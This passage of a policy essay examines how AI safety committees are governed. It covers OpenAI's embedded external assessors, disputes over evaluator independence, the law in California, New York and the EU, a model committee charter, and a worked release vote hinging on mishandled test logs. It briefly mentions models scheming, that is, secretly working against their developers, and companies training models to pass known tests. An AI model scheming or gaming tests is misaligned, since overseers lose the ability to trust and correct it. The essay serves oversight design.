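The trust is more independent of management than OpenAI's committee, but it is less directly involved in release decisions. If someone discovered a serious danger the day before a release, OpenAI's committee could act immediately, but only if someone told it about the danger.

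### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's committee may soon have a source of information outside management. In September 2026 frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Altman was among those who made the commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced a first group of four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

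The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For the other two, it draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
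| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; a more complete assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and correct their training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

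Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

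That rule could do more damage than a missing document. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning would have to tell an outsider while the company was listening, like a nurse who can criticise staffing cuts only in front of the executive who made them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

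The assessors can publish in a meaningful but limited way. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for confidential material to be removed. Apollo has a similar arrangement, and OpenAI may not request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs either a formal statement from OpenAI or its own proof to publish something it learned from an employee. If OpenAI refuses to give the statement, Apollo can publish the refusal.

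Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, since publishing one too early would help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that the company's tests are badly designed.

Under its agreement, Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the agreement's most serious limit. The Hugging Face incident began with models in testing, so if an assessor noticed the next such problem early, the public might learn nothing about it. However, the Safety and Security Committee receives Transluce's full report, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to it. This could become the most valuable part of the programme, because it gives the committee evidence that company leaders haven't edited.

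The committee's information still isn't fully independent, because OpenAI chose the assessors, must approve the individuals Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and this should discourage unreasonable refusals.

### Whether the assessors are independent

The assessors can only advise, so the programme's value depends on whether people believe their findings. For this reason, people now dispute whether the assessors themselves are independent.

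In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, said that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. Transluce easily meets the payment condition because it takes nothing from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

The lack of a fee removes one conflict of interest, but another remains. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, though the two sides haven't finalised the details. An evaluator's reputation and future research may depend on companies letting it back in, just as a commercial ethics board depends on sponsors returning, and an evaluator can be aware of this without any threat from OpenAI.

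The forum's longer standard, AEF-1, published in December 2025, includes a checklist for disclosing conditions and conflicts. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum according to its *Governance* page, will use AEF-1 to report on its work at OpenAI. It will therefore describe its own independence using a form from a group it leads. Doctors and accountants also write many of their own professional rules, but those rules benefit from outside criticism.

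In December, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman reviewed the AEF-1 standard and found several gaps, described in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). One question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company under review or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks about the previous four years.

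Bak-Coleman gives two real examples. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. The METR team that assessed Anthropic before its share sale included someone who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR appears to have disclosed those talks itself, since Bak-Coleman's link leads to the disclosures in METR's report. The evaluators therefore disclosed more than the checklist required, but a less scrupulous organisation could have filled it in just as truthfully and revealed nothing.

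Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question in AEF-1 would reveal a pending job offer, though AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would surely cover one. Specific questions matter because people tend to answer only what they are asked. The FDA's disclosure form has a similar gap for patient representatives. Adding questions about recent jobs and pending offers would take a few lines. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may already close part of the gap in AEF-1.

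The standard also doesn't expressly forbid a lab's competitor from controlling the lab's evaluator. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it. Research on FDA committees gives little guidance about whether such a tie would make an evaluator harsher or more lenient, because members paid by a sponsor's competitors were sometimes more favorable to the sponsor.

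Goodfire's tie to OpenAI may matter more. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a press report cited by Mowshowitz, and Goodfire reportedly declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, so it seems better to treat Goodfire as useful technical help than as an independent check.

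Bak-Coleman (2026) had already argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's members share staff, board members and donors with one another and with the industry. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose supporters try to do as much good as possible with their donations and careers, and often worry about AI catastrophes. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked some evaluators for the same ties.

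These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. Donors who fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming findings, while donors who own shares in AI companies might prefer reassuring ones. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for not requiring evaluators to disclose such holdings. Listing each evaluator's large donors and those donors' stakes in AI companies would let readers judge the risk of bias, and would be much easier than assembling a group of experts with no connections.

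Even with better disclosure, OpenAI would still choose its own assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that the idea of embedded evaluators borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But those inspectors work for the government, and a plant's owner cannot pick them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. That would reduce companies' influence over evaluators' appointment and funding, but each company would still control access to its buildings and data, and which employees an evaluator may talk to.

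## Writing the charter of an AI safety committee

OpenAI's outside assessors can only report what they find. Someone with power over the company's decisions has to act on those findings, and a safety committee can do so only if its charter allows it. AI companies are largely free under the law to write that charter as they like.

### What the law already requires

California and New York require large AI companies to explain how they govern themselves, but neither state requires a safety committee. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places most of its duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework describing how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company, and which "internal governance practices" ensure that it does these reviews.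 It must also report a critical safety incident, such as a death caused by losing control of a model, within 15 days.

Under state law, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote its committee's veto into the framework, ignoring the veto would break that law. The penalty is trivial for a company of that size, and the company could rewrite the framework to remove the veto. But it would have to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, so it couldn't do this quietly.

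The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes governance duties similar to those in California's SB 53, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, which said the requirement was delayed because AI auditing is a "nascent industry". New York also dropped a proposal for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

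The European Union comes closest to asking for a committee, in a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. The code's rules for the most advanced models, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, let a company meet the commitment on oversight by giving the job to a committee of directors or another independent body. The company must provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for managing risk, and it may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

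However, the company makes that judgement itself. The code's measure on oversight sets no minimum number of outsiders and doesn't give the committee a veto. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy based mainly on the code. It would save a company some drafting, but a charter needs to describe the committee's powers in more detail than the code does.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. The document mentions the company's Safety and Security Committee only as a body that oversees material changes to the framework, and leaves out the committee's power to halt a release. California's penalty for breaking a framework might therefore not apply if OpenAI ignored that power.

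### A model charter

The charter below is for a seven-member committee that is legally separate from the company and has a contract with it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares internal and external bodies. Management can disband an internal body, and its decisions are very hard to make legally binding. An external body can bind the company by contract but finds it harder to learn what happens inside.

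The last column rates the evidence for each clause, which comes mainly from medicine and partly from research on company boards. "Well supported" means the evidence is strong, "suggestive" means it is weak or indirect, and "untested" means the clause is based on reasoning or common practice. No study appears to have tested any of these clauses on an AI safety committee.

| Clause | Rule | Evidence |
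|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company notifies the committee before every large training run, extensive internal use and release | Untested |
| Appointment and removal | The outsiders fill vacancies; members serve one five-year term; nobody can remove a member because of a vote | Untested |
| Membership | Five outsiders and two employees who don't build or sell models; at least four of the outsiders can follow the technical evidence | Suggestive |
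| Pay | A fixed fee, with extra for urgent meetings, and no company shares | Suggestive |
| Barred ties | Outsiders have not worked for the company in the past four years, will not join it for two years after leaving, and own no shares in it or its direct competitors | Suggestive |
| Recusal | An outside conflicts officer decides; the member answers questions and then leaves | Suggestive |
| Executives | They attend as witnesses, leave before the discussion and have no vote | Untested |
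| Staff and access | The committee has its own analysts, who can read logs and test results and talk to any employee in private | Suggestive |
| Thresholds | The company and the committee agree on danger thresholds, and how many times to run each test, before testing starts | Well supported |
| Power to delay | A release needs four votes; any two members can pause a test or training run for 72 hours | Untested |
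| Deadlines | The committee decides within 14 days of receiving a complete file; if it misses the deadline, the model stays unreleased | Untested |
| Dissent | Members write down a provisional view before meeting, and anyone who disagrees with the result can attach reasons | Untested |
| Publication | The committee publishes its votes and reasons within 30 days and explains anything it leaves out | Untested |

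**Scope.** No medical study has compared committees that step in at different stages. The reason to cover training and internal use is that models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Apollo Research also argues that testing a finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model and how the company responded to warning signs. Apollo stands to benefit because it plans to offer such reviews, but a committee that first hears of a model at the end of training can't get earlier evidence if nobody kept it.

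The charter has to require the company to notify the committee of its plans automatically. Schuett and colleagues report that nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

**Appointment and removal.** This clause lets the committee choose its own successors and forbids removing members over substantive decisions, as Schuett and colleagues propose. The clearest medical example of the risk in removal is the dismissal of the entire US vaccine committee. IRBs that find outside members by word of mouth illustrate the risk in appointment. This evidence comes from cases and interviews, so the clause counts as untested. Schuett and colleagues would have a special committee choose the first members, since a bad start can end a committee. Google closed an AI council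 in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members.

Committee members who pick their own successors could choose like-minded friends. Advertising vacancies would help, as would letting the company's directors reject a candidate if they give written reasons.

**Membership.** English hospitals with more doctors on their boards had better ratings, and companies with a financial expert on the audit committee had to correct their accounts less often. There is less evidence for having a majority of outsiders, and research on audit committees gives little reason to exclude insiders altogether. The two employees are there because they know how the company works. The company should need the outsiders' consent to dismiss or demote them.

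The charter should also require at least four outsiders to be present at any vote, to avoid the weakness in the attendance rule for American IRBs. Most AI ethics boards have had between 10 and 20 members, according to Schuett and colleagues. Seven members is a compromise, because a larger committee can divide more work but needs more experts, who are scarce.

**Pay and barred ties.** In one large study, FDA committee members whose only ties were to a drug's sponsor tended to favour that sponsor. Other studies were less clear, so the evidence for barring members from owning company shares is only suggestive. The source of members' fees may matter too. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may appear on Facebook and Instagram, gets its money from a trust that the company funds several years in advance. An AI company could do the same, so that it can't cut the committee's budget after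 an unwelcome decision. The charter could also provide extra pay for urgent meetings, which many DSMB members reported was missing from their contracts.

The four-year limit copies the period that the journal PNAS uses for disclosures, and no study shows that four years is better than two or six. Broad index funds should be exempt, or almost anyone with a pension could be barred.

**Recusal.** Some IRB members with a conflict of interest never told an official about it, so a committee can't rely on members to report their own conflicts. Apollo Research withdraws staff from an evaluation if they are considered to have a financial interest in the company concerned. A charter has to go further and name the person who decides whether a member has a conflict. That person should not be a committee member or a company employee, though the IRB evidence doesn't show that such an officer would work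 better than self-reporting.

The clause on executives is modelled on the open and closed sessions of DSMBs. It has not been tested, but the obstruction by executives at the Countess of Chester Hospital shows why it matters.

**Staff and access.** DSMBs rely on a separate statistician, and outside directors did better at companies that outsiders could easily understand. Both facts support giving the committee its own analysts, though neither shows how much difference they would make. The analysts also need computing power so that they can repeat tests as well as question them. The European code counts computing power among the resources for managing risk. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can bury important facts in long documents, and part-time members are unlikely to find them without help.

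The head of the analysts needs protection too. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, says that disciplining a firm's chief risk officer should often require approval from a majority of its non-executive directors. The committee's charter could likewise require a majority of its outside members to approve disciplining its chief analyst.

SB 53 requires large AI companies to let employees who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone accused in them. Three months is too long to wait if a model is already misbehaving, so the charter should require each report to go to the chief analyst the same day.

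**Thresholds.** The thresholds clause is the only well-supported one, and its support comes mainly from mathematics. An AI company can mislead itself by repeating a test until it likes the result, just as repeated looks at a drug trial's data make a false alarm more likely. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe in one run, and the company makes five independent runs and reports only the best, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Agreeing in advance to use one run, or the average of five, prevents this increase.

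The mathematics can't show where the threshold should be. The European code requires signatories to define measurable risk levels and leave a safety margin, but each company chooses its own levels.

Nobody has shown that committees with binding powers protect people better than those that only advise. Schuett and colleagues point out that a contract giving the committee power to delay a release can't physically stop the company from going ahead, and that the worst legal consequence is having to pay for the breach. The contract should therefore set a penalty much larger than the likely profit from releasing a model early.

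The charter reverses the IRB rule that makes approval easier than refusal. In urgent cases, two members can stop a training run for three days, because a mistaken pause of that length does relatively little harm. Only the full committee can approve a model's release.

A deadline of 14 calendar days is tight, since some British ethics committees took weeks to decide on a single trial, but a committee with full-time analysts should be able to meet it. If the release could go ahead when the committee missed the deadline, the company could secure it by prolonging the argument.

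**Dissent and publication.** Researchers could study financial ties on FDA committees only because the votes were public. Publication lets others check a committee's decisions, though this doesn't prove that it makes them safer. The charter can borrow a rule from SB 53 that lets a company remove trade secrets or security details from its published documents if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The company must keep the full version for five years.

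### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Researchers write a drug trial's protocol before they see any results. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a safety case, an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that industries with serious safety risks have long used safety cases. But an AI company can write its safety case after testing the model and choose the argument that fits the results. The clause on thresholds is therefore more important for an AI company than for a drug company, whose protocol already limits what it can change.

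A trial also has a control group, which shows what happens without the drug. An AI committee can compare a new model with an old one in tests, but it can't observe what would happen in the world without the new model. Past releases are little help in judging the risk of rare disasters. If a company has released 50 models without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be almost 6% per release, because at that risk, 50 releases would all avoid catastrophe about one time in 20 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). The committee has to rely on tests, so it needs analysts who can judge their quality.

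The rule that keeps interim results from a trial's sponsor cannot apply to an AI company, which has to see its own test results to fix the model. The committee's analysts could instead keep some tests secret and run them only on the final version, so that the company cannot train the model to pass them. This way of running a committee is untested, and each test loses some of its value once the company has seen it.

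DSMBs can manage with advisory powers partly because IRBs and the FDA can stop a trial themselves. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an AI company to get government approval before releasing a model. The company's safety committee may therefore be the last check on a release, which is a strong argument for giving it a veto. An advisory committee would be easier to defend if a regulator gained the power to block releases.

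The charter should require five votes before the company lets the public download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the company can't get every copy back. By contrast, a sponsor can stop giving patients a drug, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

The shortage of experts without ties to AI companies makes the clauses about membership and barred ties the hardest to meet. If the committee can't fill its seats, it should shorten the four-year limit before it lowers its standard of expertise. It should keep the ban on owning company shares, because an expert who wants the seat can sell their shares.

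Shorter deadlines and commercial secrets change the details of the charter more than its principles. A committee that meets four times a year, as Google's council planned to, could not oversee releases that happen every few weeks. Members have to sign confidentiality agreements, but those agreements should let them tell the company's directors and the authorities about a danger. There is no reason to copy the rule that silences DSMB members who resign.

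### One release decision

Suppose a company wants to release a model on day 22 because it expects a rival to launch a similar one on day 24. The company gives the committee notice and a complete file on day 1, so the committee has until day 15 to decide.

In January the two sides agreed on a test of 200 simulated attacks on well-defended computer networks. If the model succeeds in more than 10% of them, the company must add safeguards that lower the success rate to 10% or less before general release. Four members must agree that the model is within the limit. The company reports 16 successes, or 8%.

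On day 3, the conflicts officer reviews a professor on the committee who advises a software firm. The AI company plans to buy that firm's monitoring system for the new model. The professor sees no conflict because the AI company doesn't pay her, but the officer rules that releasing the model would benefit her client. She can answer questions about monitoring but must then leave, so four outsiders and the two employees remain.

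On day 4 the analysts read the logs and find that the test computer crashed during 50 of the attacks. The company had counted all 50 as failures by the model. Excluding those 50, the model succeeded in 16 of 150 attacks, or 10.7%. The analysts repeat the 50 attacks, and the model succeeds in nine. The total is now 25 out of 200, or 12.5%.

| How to count the 50 crashed attacks | Successes | Rate | Within the 10% limit? |
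|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 16 of 200 | 8% | Yes |
| Leave them out | 16 of 150 | 10.7% | No |
| Repeat them | 25 of 200 | 12.5% | No |

The company objects that the repeats gave the model a second chance. It also argues that 200 attacks are too few to rule out a true rate below 10%, even though the model succeeded in 12.5% of them. The chief analyst replies that the model remembered nothing from the first attempt and had no extra time. She accepts the point about sample size but says both sides agreed in January that the limit applies to the measured rate. They set the limit at 10% partly to allow for sampling error.

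By the morning of day 13, each member has written down a provisional view. Three would accept the company's figure and three would not. The head of research answers questions for an hour and leaves. Nobody changes sides, so the committee splits 3–3, with both employees and one outsider voting that the model is within the limit. The general release can't go ahead because it needed four votes.

The committee then votes 5–1 to let the company offer the model to 200 security firms with verified identities. Meanwhile, the company adds safeguards. On day 27 the analysts rerun all 200 attacks, and six (3%) succeed. The committee approves general release on day 29, a week later than the company wanted and five days after its rival's launch. The committee publishes the votes and reasons without describing the attacks, and the three members who accepted the original figure attach their dissent.

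### The same decision under weaker charters

Each row of the next table changes only one clause. Suppose that the professor would have voted for release, and that two of the three opponents wrote that they would have accepted the 8% figure if the logs had supported it.

| Weaker clause | What happens |
|---|---|
| Members decide on their own recusal | The professor stays, and the company wins 4–3 |
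| The committee has no analysts or access to logs | Members see only the 8% figure, and the company wins 5–1 |
| The company can set the threshold after the test | It proposes 15%, and the model passes at 12.5% |
| A missed deadline allows the release | The three supporters refuse to hold a vote, and the company releases the model on day 22 |
| The committee can only advise | The chief executive reads the objections and can release the model anyway |

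The example is designed to make every clause matter. If the model had succeeded in 40% of the attacks, the professor's vote would probably have changed nothing, and if it had succeeded in 1%, all these charters would have allowed the release. The example also doesn't show that the delay under the strict charter was right. Perhaps nobody would have misused the model, in which case the company lost a week for nothing.

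The problem would be easier to discover later under some of the weak charters than under others. An overruled committee can publish its objections, and a missed deadline leaves a gap in the minutes. But if the committee had no analysts, the minutes would show a result of 8%, a limit of 10% and a vote of 5–1, and readers would have no reason to ask about the 50 crashes.
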